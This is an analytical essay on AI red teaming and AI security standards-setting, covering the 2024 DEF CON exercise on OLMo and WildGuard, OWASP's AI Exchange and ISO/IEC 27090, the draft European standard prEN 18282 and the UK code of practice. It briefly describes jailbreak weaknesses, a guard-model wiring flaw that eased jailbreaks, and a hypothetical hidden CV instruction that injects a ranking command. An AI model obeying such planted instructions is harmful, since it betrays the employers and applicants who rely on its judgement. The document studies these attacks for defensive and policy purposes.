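AI Village ran a different exercise in August 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "less flashy and more procedural". Participants tested one model, OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model meant to catch harmful requests and answers. They looked for "flaws", which the organisers defined as behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

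This definition works only if someone has stated the intent. The organisers therefore rewrote OLMo's model card, which describes the model's purpose and performance, and deliberately filled it with claims too ambitious to be true. A good report had to give evidence of a problem, show that it mattered and show that it contradicted the card. Participants had to show that a kind of input was statistically likely to produce failures, not just that the model had given one bad answer.

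*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written partly by members of the judging panel, records that 495 participants submitted 200 reports. The prize money paid was $7,400 according to the paper and $7,850 according to the conference's own account. The panel treated each report as a small scientific argument and sent most back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown only one example of a well-known failure.

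One security engineer kept submitting single jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and kept the $500 prizes for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and submitted so many that the panel stopped paying the small prize for them at the end of the first day. The engineer learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. Any reward scheme for AI flaws involves the same trade-off between keeping people interested and paying for the same trick many times.

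A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice, which it gave readily and sometimes made up. The panel changed the model card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues connect the change to two real incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Those incidents harmed clients and courts even though nobody had attacked the chatbot. The fix was modest, since a disclaimer helps only people who read it, but the reporting process had at least uncovered the problem.

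Such reports were uncommon. Most participants tried to get past the safeguards and extract harmful content, and the vast majority of reports concerned content filtering. McGregor and colleagues see this as typical of DEF CON's audience. This pattern is unusually direct evidence of practitioners' habits, because the rules rewarded any important departure from the model card. However, the card's specific promises about WildGuard may have drawn participants towards filtering. Nurses or accountants given the same rules might have looked for other kinds of problems.

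### Criticism from inside the conference

In February 2025, DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first *Hackers' Almanack*. Its chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", and Cattell, who had helped run both exercises, wrote much of it. Axios covered it in *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) as heads of state gathered in Paris to discuss AI.

Cattell argues that red teaming is supposed to find unknown problems, while ordinary software tests check for known ones. But when policymakers demand red teaming of AI, Cattell says, companies in practice run a set of evaluations and report the scores. Cattell also argues that no small team at Microsoft, NIST or the EU can think of every use of a general-purpose model, and that outsiders can't properly red team a model unless its documentation makes clear what it is supposed to do.

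Cattell proposes building on software companies' existing disclosure programmes, in which outsiders report flaws and the company must respond. For AI, people could also report defective evaluations. The proposal follows medical device regulation, which Cattell says requires vague "best efforts" before release and a detailed disclosure programme afterwards. Red teaming could be part of the best efforts, and the company would decide the details.

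The Almanack criticizes how governments use red teaming but still supports it as one method among several. It advises policymakers to decide first what a system should and should not do, then design and test for that, taking into account the harm the system could cause "should that AI perform erroneously", whether through a mistake or an attack.

Cattell's 2023 event included a good deal of bias testing. But in a 2024 talk summarised by tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Cattell complained that many newcomers who call themselves AI red teamers are actually protecting brands from embarrassing output or testing for bias, and that neither is red teaming. The two are compatible if the complaint concerns the label, but buyers who order "red teaming" still can't know which service they will get.

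### What researchers object to

Purpura and colleagues summarise a similar finding by Feffer and colleagues, who concluded from the research literature that people who do red teaming do not agree on its scope, its structure or how to evaluate it. In conversations at the 2024 conference, observers also found people using the term for two kinds of test that cannot replace each other. CSET reports that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing adversarial prompts into a model, while most attendees from cyber security still took red teaming to mean breaking into networks.

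In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest evidence on how people do this work. They interviewed people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. To recruit them, they searched two sites where researchers share data and code, found 107 eligible people, and ranked them by how often others had downloaded, starred or cited their work. They invited 76, and 22 accepted, of whom twelve had created datasets and ten had reused them. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two of the researchers coded the transcripts for themes.

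In 20 of the 22 datasets, red teaming was treated as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, measured by success rate and by how much of the space was covered. In the other two, it was treated as using fixed labels to detect bad content, such as hate speech. Nineteen covered only single prompts and replies. Conversations at DEF CON in 2023 averaged about nine messages, so most of the datasets would miss failures that build up over a conversation. On when testing is enough, one interviewee said that nobody can ever call a dataset representative because the risks keep changing.

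The claim that tests favour harms that are easy to measure needs care, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make it most directly in their review of earlier work, not in their interview findings. The interviews show how it could happen. Interviewees who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm as well as its prompts. One used mostly requests for illegal suggestions because they seemed "most important and most straightforward". Another said automatic judges were unavoidable because a competition had produced over two million conversations, too many for people to read. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, who might have suggested different harms.

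Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk, and the researchers excluded datasets about security exploits. The study is therefore good evidence about the academics whose datasets others reuse, but weak evidence about security teams inside large companies. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* as members of such a team at Microsoft. They also warn that some harms are hard to measure and insist that red teaming is different from running a benchmark, so the problem is probably not confined to universities.

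### The case for borrowing more from cyber security

Some of the critics think AI red teaming has borrowed too little from security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Michael Feffer, who led the sceptical survey a year earlier, is a co-author.

In a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms before the work began, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. Real attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. For the company email assistant, that might be the model, or just as easily a badly protected mailbox password. Researchers may leave routine steps out of their papers, but that alone would not easily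 explain a gap this complete.

Security teams could bring rules of engagement, structured thinking about who might attack and why, shared tools and an established way to disclose flaws. Sinha and colleagues expect security teams to learn in return, and advise them to treat AI weaknesses with no known fix as a class of vulnerability and to build layers of protection around the model. They also want psychologists, chemists or virologists involved in tests that cover harm to mental health or help with weapons.

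While processing reports from the 2024 DEF CON exercise, the panel found that OLMo and WildGuard were connected more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Because the weakness was in the ordinary software connecting the two models, a tester who studied either model alone would have missed it.

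Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that applying security practices to it too early would impose the wrong structure. They want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI. Sinha and colleagues answer, convincingly where attacks are concerned, that the vulnerabilities are the same even if the systems differ, because an attacker takes the easiest route through either.

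The argument is less convincing for everything else, because Sinha and colleagues define a red team as one that simulates an adversary. They do discuss bias, mental health and systems that pursue unintended aims, and they compare such systems to an untrustworthy insider. But the policy researcher found that OLMo invented law without simulating an adversary, by asking an ordinary question and checking the answer against the model card. Security's disclosure process suited that report well once the organisers had widened the definition of a flaw, so a government could adopt the process without assuming that every failure involves an attacker.

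## The OWASP AI Exchange and European and international standards

The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security run separately from the Top 10, reached officials through the drafting of standards, whereas the DEF CON exercises reached them mostly through publicity and personal contact. The Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, sat on the committees writing the official documents and took its material to two projects. These were ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on attacks against AI systems, and prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity duty in the EU's AI Act. He reported on both to OWASP's board on a public mailing list, so outsiders can follow this route from volunteer text towards regulation more closely than most.

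### A delegate with two roles

Van der Veer already knew formal standards well. His slides *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024) describe him as a senior director at Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company, and as lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. He was also working on ISO/IEC 27090. He represented the Netherlands in Working Group 5 of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The working group writes the security requirements that support the AI Act.

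In May 2024, van der Veer told OWASP's board that he had been "channeling OWASP content" into this work (*CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, 2024). He had assembled 35 experts from around the world to write it, and by July he was coordinating 50.

The working group had reason to welcome a delegate who brought a draft, because the committee had a legal deadline and no standard to copy. Francisco Medeiros-Filho, one of the working group's two convenors, describes the position at the end of 2023 in StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows*, a collection of reports by experts whose standards work the EU had funded. No existing standard dealt specifically with the cybersecurity of AI systems. The committee was under pressure to reuse ISO's work without changing it, but ISO had only just started on 27090.

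Van der Veer also made the Exchange easy to reuse by keeping it free of copyright and letting anyone use it without crediting OWASP. This matters because CEN and CENELEC reserve all rights in their standards and sell them, which would be awkward if volunteers owned some of the paragraphs. The German publisher DIN Media, for example, charged 76.70 euros for a PDF of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090. However, waiving credit makes the Exchange's influence harder to trace. A committee that copies from it does not have to cite it, so a missing citation is very weak evidence that nothing was copied.

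### What liaison status allows

Some participants in the European work asked what OWASP was. Van der Veer wrote that it "wasn't always taken seriously" because it is not an official standards organisation. OWASP's involvement also depended entirely on his seat in the Dutch delegation, so it would end if he changed jobs or lost interest.

OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation, an outside body that a standards committee allows to take part in its work. The European countries approved the application in a six-week vote. For a fee of about 700 dollars a year per working group, OWASP can read the group's documents, contribute text and join its meetings.

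OWASP cannot vote on the result. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith explains that for another of the committee's standards, countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft, while liaison organisations can only comment. He counts 17 organisations with liaison or partner status in JTC 21, so OWASP is one of several groups taking part. Others include the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, and ANEC, which represents consumers.

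Since van der Veer could already read drafts and propose text as a delegate, the main gain was in standing. He told the board that members would stop seeing OWASP's material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing" and treat it as input from an official partner. He could also bring colleagues or send a substitute. The reasons he gave the board for the effort were that the committee needed help with a hard subject and that taking part was "great exposure" for OWASP. The second reason doesn't make the first less true, but it is grounds for some caution about OWASP's later claims of success.

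The board was enthusiastic and a little unprepared. Its treasurer, Bil Corry, asked whether OWASP should set up a committee, an email list or a call for volunteers, and who would direct them. By July the board had decided on a project to coordinate its links with standards bodies. Van der Veer suggested two other people for it and asked not to be part of it himself, because he wanted to spend his time on the content and the meetings. He was still waiting for CEN and CENELEC to confirm that they had received OWASP's signature.

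By 2026 the effort involved many more people than one delegate. OWASP credits 83 people with shaping the Exchange, and 17 of them with reviewing the European draft that summer. Nine of the 17 are listed in the United States and five in EU countries. Their employers include OpenAI, the banks BNP Paribas and UBS, and the American defence contractor L3Harris. The reviewers may well have been speaking only for themselves, and the draft needed people who understand attacks on AI. But "the community" here is whoever had the time and interest to volunteer, whereas someone has to decide who sits on a national delegation, even though delegations have their own gaps. Most of the reviewers also live outside the countries where the standard will support the law.

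### How "failures" dropped out of ISO/IEC 27090

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the same year as the Exchange. Medeiros-Filho gives its early title as "Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence systems". The word "failures" could have covered many harms that involve no attacker.

The word "failures" disappeared in stages. The English title of ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the draft that went out for international comment, mentions only security threats, but the description of its scope still includes "security threats and failures". DIN Media's German title for the draft also mentioned failures. When ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) appeared on 14 October 2026, both the title and the scope had "compromises" instead. In security, a compromise is a breach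 of a system's defences, and an AI system can fail without one.

The finished text seems to match its new name. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on a website about ISO's security standards, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of deliberate attack, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. IsecT's reviewer complains that the standard largely disregards accidents, including design flaws and bugs, as well as threats from insiders at the organisations that develop or use AI.

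The editors may simply have corrected a title that was broader than the document's contents. The scope of the 2025 draft says it will address threats and failures, but then offers information about the consequences of security threats and ways to detect and mitigate them, without mentioning failures again. The change still looks like the narrowing that critics of security-led guidance worry about, and OWASP was involved at the time. But the committee responsible, SC 27, specialises in information security, so it hardly needed OWASP's influence to focus on attackers.

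The Exchange may have shaped the rest. Van der Veer told the board in February 2025 that OWASP had succeeded in contributing the Exchange's framework to the ISO project. The main attacks IsecT lists (poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection) also all appear in van der Veer's slides from February 2024. But most of these are standard research terms, so both documents would probably contain them anyway.

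Two matches are more informative. The first is output injection, where the model's answer carries an attack into another system, a less obvious entry in a list of AI threats. The second is how threats are sorted. An annex to the ISO standard maps attacks to life cycle stages and to the assets they damage, and a table in the slides sorts threats by life cycle, attack surface and asset. Neither match would prove much on its own, but a contributor worked on both documents and reported the contribution as it happened, so some borrowing is likely.

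A vendor's blog has put OWASP's contribution to the standard at 70 pages, but DIN Media lists the entire 2025 draft at 46. Even if the whole draft came from the Exchange and the pages were the same size, at most about two thirds of the contribution could have been included unshortened. Both figures could be correct, because editors condense what they receive and may not accept all of it. The page count is therefore not a reliable measure of influence. OWASP's *AI Exchange* homepage now makes the vaguer claim that its guidance "shaped" the standard, which is more plausible but harder to test.

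ISO/IEC 27090 also has limited force, because it offers information to organisations of any kind and size but does not oblige them to do anything. The European draft could matter more, because a company that follows it might one day be presumed to comply with part of a law.

### The European draft so far

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems are those used where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in screening job applicants. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, and prEN 18282 is meant to show companies how to comply with that paragraph.

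The formal CEN and CENELEC project began on 2 October 2024, according to its record at DIN, the German standards body. By February 2025 the text seemed nearly ready. That month, in *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board that the working group had approved the draft and that the European Commission and EU countries had begun a consultation on it on 7 February. He expected results on 7 March and proposed a publicity campaign for that week, with the message that practitioners keep standards practical and out of the "ivory tower". One recipient of this update was Andrew van der Stock, who had discussed his own text on credit card handling with Visa some twenty years earlier.

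The draft took another 15 months to reach public enquiry, the stage at which countries vote and anyone can comment through a national standards body. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), by November 2025 the working group had finished aligning the text with the committee's other standards and had sent it to the Commission for a preview. CEN and CENELEC's catalogue shows that the draft was submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026, though it was due on 27 August 2025. Each country then sets its own comment period, which in Lithuania ran from 15 May to 14 July.

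The catalogue entry gives no result for the vote but lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, which looks achievable. The committee's standard on quality management took about eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to adoption in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be adopted in mid-January.

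The vote matters more than usual because it may be the only one. Normally, after a draft passes enquiry, the committee revises it in response to comments, and countries vote again on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that the delayed AI standards could skip this second vote if the first was positive. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explain that comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version of the standard. ETUC reports that some of the committee's experts objected and that its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

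If CEN and CENELEC use the shortcut for prEN 18282, no one's comments will affect the first edition, including those from OWASP's 17 reviewers. People who were in the working group while it wrote the draft will have the most influence over that edition. That favours organisations such as OWASP, which had someone there from the start, over a charity or small company that first saw the text in May 2026.

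Publication alone would not give the standard legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will check each published standard against the Act and cite it in the EU's Official Journal only if they find it reflects the law accurately. The catalogue still marks prEN 18282 as not harmonised.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. If that later date applies, publishing the standard in January 2027 would leave companies less than eleven months to implement it, and even less if they wait for the Official Journal to cite it.

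### Who chose the categories?

The longest clause of the draft covers which attacks companies should guard against and how. If OWASP's volunteers designed this clause, it should resemble the Exchange. The table compares the draft's headings with the categories in Article 15(5) and the threats in van der Veer's 2024 slides.

| Article 15(5) | Heading in the draft | Exchange, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
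| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Training data poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning, during development or at runtime |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Evasion |
| Confidentiality attacks | Confidentiality attacks | Model theft, model inversion, membership inference and several kinds of data leak |
| Model flaws | Model flaws | No separate entry |
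| – | Threats related to generative AI models | Prompt injection, output containing an injection attack |
| – | No separate heading | Denial of model service |

The first five headings and their subheadings follow the Act, in the Act's order. Article 15(5) calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, and the draft has sections called "Prevent", "Detect", "Respond", "Resolve" and "Control" under each of the five categories. The Exchange instead groups threats by whether an attacker strikes through ordinary use of the system, during its development, or by breaking into it while it runs. "Model flaws" is an odd item in a list of attacks, and the slides have nothing like it, but the working group gave it all five subsections because the Act mentions it.

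The draft's statement of scope also repeats most of Article 15(5) nearly word for word. By the standard of evidence that showed Visa's use of the OWASP web list, this proves copying, but in the opposite direction, since the standards committee took a list that lawmakers had written.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before the Exchange began. The proposed wording, which Medeiros-Filho quotes, already named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, so lawmakers did not get the core of the wording from the Exchange. The final Act added model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and three of the five verbs. Practitioners may have suggested some of these additions during the negotiations, but in messages to the board, van der Veer claims credit only for work on the standards.

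The scope seems to have moved closer to the law over time. DIN's project record describes it differently, as covering AI-specific cybersecurity and helping organisations meet "applicable product regulatory requirements". By May 2026 the working group had replaced this with the Act's list. The Commission had seen the text at least twice by then and may have asked for the change, since it must eventually decide whether the standard reflects the law, and that is easier to check if the draft mirrors the article.

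Prompt injection has come first in every edition of OWASP's list for language models, but Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention it. The working group defined direct and indirect prompt injection and added a section on generative AI, but that section takes up about a page at most and has none of the five subsections that the other categories have. Data poisoning gets more than two pages. If the committee had simply followed OWASP's priorities, it would have given prompt injection more space than data poisoning.

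### Was any of it adopted verbatim?

The boldest claim for the Exchange appears in the slides of February 2024: "Content adopted verbatim by CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 for the AI Act". The dates make this hard to accept as written. Working Group 5 had scheduled its first meeting for 25 January 2024, only 25 days before the slides, and its formal project did not start until October. A smaller task group had worked on the subject until December 2023, but the only deliverable Medeiros-Filho reports from it was an analysis of gaps in existing standards.

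So there was no draft standard that could have included the content. Van der Veer probably meant that the group had accepted the Exchange's text as working material, which is plausible and still quite an achievement for a volunteer project. He used other terms loosely on the same slide, which lists CEN and CENELEC alongside NIST and MITRE as the Exchange's "active liaisons" months before OWASP had completed the paperwork.

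A year later he had a stronger claim, because the working group had by then approved a complete draft. That draft is not public, and according to ETUC's newsletter, all of the committee's unfinished projects are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't compare the February 2025 text with the one that went to enquiry. They can see that the working group spent months aligning the draft with other standards and that the description of its scope changed, but they can't tell how much of OWASP's wording remained after fifteen months of editing.

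The 2026 text is easier to check because a free sample of CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes the table of contents, the introduction and some of the definitions. These definitions credit EU laws and ISO standards but not OWASP. The working group took its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so anything the Exchange contributed to the ISO project could have reached the European text that way as well as through van der Veer's own seat.

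The Exchange's most visible trace is in an annex that recommends three organisational controls: an AI management system, good software engineering practice in AI development, and attention to AI in the company's existing security management. The Exchange includes the same three among its governance controls, as AIPROGRAM, DEVPROGRAM and SECPROGRAM. The first and third are unremarkable, since ISO already has standards for managing AI and information security. The second is closer to van der Veer's concerns. In his slides, he complains that AI teams often neglect "software engineering best practices", and he led the ISO standard that was meant to help. This is consistent with his having influenced the annex, but he could have drawn on either the Exchange or his ISO work. The annex is only informative, so a company can ignore it and still conform to the standard it belongs to.

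Any copied passages are more likely to be in the detailed measures against each attack, which fill about twelve pages after the sample ends. A researcher with the full draft could settle much of the question in a day or two. OWASP keeps the Exchange's text on GitHub, which stores a dated history of every change. The researcher could search the version from January 2025, before the working group's approval, for long runs of words that also appear in the measures, excluding passages that come from the Act or older ISO standards. The dates are essential because the Exchange's volunteers have also been reading the drafts, so text could have been copied from the standard to the website.

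The Exchange's contact with the working group is well documented. The same person led the Exchange and sat in the working group, and he told colleagues what he was doing at the time. The working group therefore very likely used some of the Exchange's material, but there is little evidence so far of how much of the 2026 text came from it. OWASP's present claim to have "shaped" the draft is reasonable, but a claim that the draft used the material "verbatim" would need a comparison of the two texts.

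The secrecy that makes this so difficult has also drawn official criticism. In summer 2025, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts harmonised standards for AI. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Publishing successive drafts, with a record of who proposed each major change, would answer the question about OWASP and many more important ones about companies that disclose less than OWASP about their contributions.

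The Commission also wants to widen participation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes a proposal from October that would let other standards development organisations contribute to European standards and allow wider use of outside technical specifications. This could give documents like the Exchange a more direct route into regulation. Whether it would help OWASP depends on who counts as a standards development organisation, a point on which members of the European committee had doubts.

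### A definition that requires an attacker

The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the work needed to make them resilient against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". The working group took this definition from Recital 76 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised" third parties, which is slightly broader because people can meddle with a system without permission but mean no harm. Both wordings require an attempt by someone outside.

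Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applications. An applicant hides a line of white text in a CV, telling the model to put that application first. This is an indirect prompt injection, which the draft clearly covers. The same tool might also rank women lower because it learned from the company's past hiring. That could harm far more people, but it isn't an attack, so it falls outside the standard.

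A bug that shows one applicant's file to another is harder to classify. The draft defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, without mentioning an attacker. The bug would therefore be a cybersecurity incident, even though preventing it would not count as cybersecurity. The term "model flaws" is also unclear. A flaw can do damage by itself, but the introduction refers to the "exploitation of model flaws", which suggests that the working group meant flaws that someone exploits. An auditor would need clearer wording, and the enquiry was a good opportunity to ask for it.

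One of the four principles in the draft's introduction is that the standard does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights. Another part of Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, and the committee is writing separate standards for those and for several of the Act's other duties. The biased ranking tool could therefore still break the law. The draft's final annex lists which of the Act's requirements the standard aims to cover, so following the standard would not create a presumption that a company complies with the rest.

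The Exchange was broader than the draft in some respects. Van der Veer's 2024 slides have a group of controls for limiting the effects of unwanted model behaviour, whatever its cause. These include human oversight, continuous validation, transparency, explainability and tests for unwanted bias. The slides also cover conventional attacks such as password guessing, which the draft leaves to other security standards. A company would need those other standards too, because an attacker who wants to change the ranking of job applicants may find it easier to steal a recruiter's password than to fool the model.

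The Act had already separated cybersecurity from oversight, accuracy and data governance, and the working group had to fit its text into one of those categories. Volunteers had written about bias and oversight in a guide to AI security, but a different part of the law dealt with those subjects. So the practitioners did not persuade officials to leave accidents out.

Some of the protection may still carry across the boundary, as limits on an email assistant's permissions do. For model poisoning, the draft calls for "impact limitation". If the company allows its ranking tool only to suggest an order, and never to reject anyone automatically, a recruiter has a chance to notice that the tool has put every woman at the bottom.

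## The United Kingdom's AI security code and the ETSI standard

The British government wrote its own voluntary code on AI security, whereas a volunteer brought a draft to the European committee. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned research, held a consultation and published the code on 31 January 2025. It planned to take the text to the European standards body ETSI. OWASP had little visible influence on the code's structure, but an OWASP project leader wrote the official guide to following the code.

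DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has provisions worded "shall", which anyone who adopts the code must meet, and others worded "should", which are recommendations. Most of the duties fall on developers and on "system operators", the organisations that deploy an AI system.

### Research and consultation

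DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, issued in May 2024, contained a draft with 12 principles and summarised the research behind it. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University reviewed publications and interviewed experts for DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They found 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations. DSIT was therefore ranking risks with little evidence of actual harm, as OWASP's volunteers had done in 2023.

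In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI. Industry produced 28% of the 415 sources on AI security that researchers at Queen's University Belfast analysed.

Practitioners' advice came in mainly through a fourth study, Garraghan's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (2024). Peter Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and runs Mindgard, an AI security company. He found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources. According to Mindgard's web page of the same name, the search covered technical blogs and initiatives such as OWASP as well as academic and government work. Garraghan concluded that the risks strongly justified new recommendations. He may well be right, but his company stood to gain from that conclusion.

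The consultation ran for 12 weeks and drew 123 replies, 68% of them from organisations. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a code followed by a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Some opponents saw no need for another standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once.

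### What the code's citations show

OWASP appears to have influenced the code more than any other organisation, judging by the code's citations. DSIT lists sources under most of the principles, and OWASP appears under ten of the 13. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) appears under seven, MITRE under five and NIST under two.

The count is misleading because DSIT states that it based the code on the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC published with American and other partners in November 2023. Footnotes in the draft link 10 of its 12 principles to headings in those guidelines. Eight of the principles' titles, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Model the threats to your system", match NCSC headings word for word.

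OWASP appears in the lists because Mindgard matched its publications, among others, to the principles. DSIT printed the matches to indicate "where there are crossovers", so the lists don't record which publications DSIT drew on.

Principle 4 shows how loosely the lists of sources are tied to the text. In the draft, it dealt with user interactions and included limits on how often people could query a model. After the consultation, DSIT renamed it, made human oversight its subject and moved or rewrote most of its provisions, but left the same four sources, including OWASP, listed underneath. The list is therefore weak evidence of where either version came from.

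The label "OWASP 2024" is also easy to misread. According to the draft's bibliography, it refers to the AI Exchange, not the better-known Top 10 for LLM applications.

Practitioners may still have influenced the code indirectly, through the NCSC's guidelines. The NCSC wrote these with industry experts, and David C's post for the agency that August had drawn on informal sources. But DSIT's documents can't show how much those sources affected the guidelines.

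### An OWASP leader writes the guide

OWASP's influence is much easier to see in the implementation guide. Only 45% of the 107 respondents who answered the question thought the draft code gave enough detail, while 32% thought it didn't. DSIT wrongly called the 45% "a majority", but it responded to the complaint by commissioning the guide from the technology company Kainos.

The author was John Sotiropoulos, the security architect who had explained the ranking in the first LLM list to the press in 2023. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that presents the code and guide, describes him as co-lead of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed every version. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, adds that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also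 reviewed it.

The guide has a column of references beside each provision. The table compares a rough count from that column, for provisions 1.1 to 7.2, with the lists in the code.

| Organisation | Principles in the code that list it | References in the guide, provisions 1.1 to 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | 7 | 45 |
| OWASP | 10 | 44 |
| NIST | 2 | 26 |
| MITRE | 5 | 10 |

The citations in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* mean more, because Sotiropoulos chose them while writing the advice and often built the advice around them. He advises a company building a chatbot to train its staff on at least the official guidelines and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. For a fraud detection system, he recommends the AI Exchange as the reference for threats and controls. He also draws on OWASP's advice on deepfakes and its lists for other kinds of software.

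Sotiropoulos co-leads the OWASP list, which gives him a reason to recommend it. He cites OWASP 44 times, but he cites the NCSC just as often, and officials checked his work. Few alternatives offered advice as specific to language models, so a less involved author would probably have cited OWASP too, though perhaps less often.

OWASP (2025) announced on the day of publication that its guidelines offered "a supporting foundation" for the government's. The phrase describes the guide fairly but somewhat overstates OWASP's contribution to the code.

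The guide also suggests that small organisations keep their training current by noting developments such as a new version of OWASP's Top 10. OWASP's volunteers can therefore keep influencing what these organisations teach their staff without DSIT revising the guide. The payment card rules once had a similar arrangement, but merchants had to follow those rules, whereas this guide is voluntary.

Such references can also become outdated. The guide refers readers to "LLM03" for supply chain risks, but since OWASP reordered its list in August 2026, LLM03 has been the entry for excessive agency.

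Official British guidance also explicitly cites the 2023 DEF CON exercise, though the citation is minor. In the guide, Sotiropoulos recommends the organisers' report as training material for companies that develop large language models.

### Where four of the provisions came from

The code's general structure came from the NCSC, but individual provisions have more varied histories.

Provision 2.6 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks. This closely resembles OWASP's advice on excessive agency, but the resemblance is weak evidence of OWASP's influence, since security engineers were limiting permissions long before language models existed. The guide explicitly connects the two, telling chatbot developers to check their designs against OWASP's entry. It also includes an exercise in which developers list every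 system the chatbot can reach, with the chatbot's permissions on each, and ask a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them.

Like OWASP's entry, this advice applies even without an attacker. Sotiropoulos warns that an AI system's actions "are not fully predictable" and can be manipulated, and asks developers to consider what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order. A company that did this exercise for its email assistant would notice that the assistant could delete messages.

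The draft of Principle 3, on threat modelling, copied its heading from the NCSC and quoted an NCSC passage suggesting that companies consider the effects on users and wider society if an AI component "becomes compromised or behaves unexpectedly". The final code drops the passage and gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks to consider. The last two extract information about a model's training data. The NCSC source was broader than the final text, so DSIT introduced the narrower focus itself during editing.

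The draft said that evaluations should involve red teaming or other adversarial testing. Some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. Practitioners had made red teaming popular without settling what it meant, so DSIT removed the term and recommended independent security testers instead.

The same edit removed a requirement that developers "validate that AI models perform as intended through testing". The final version requires a security assessment and testing before deployment, but doesn't say that the tests must check whether the system works as intended. An assistant that gives customers the wrong cancellation date should have failed the test in the draft, but could pass a security assessment. The code recommends that operators check their logs to see whether models still produce the desired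 outputs, which might catch the error, but only after customers have started receiving it.

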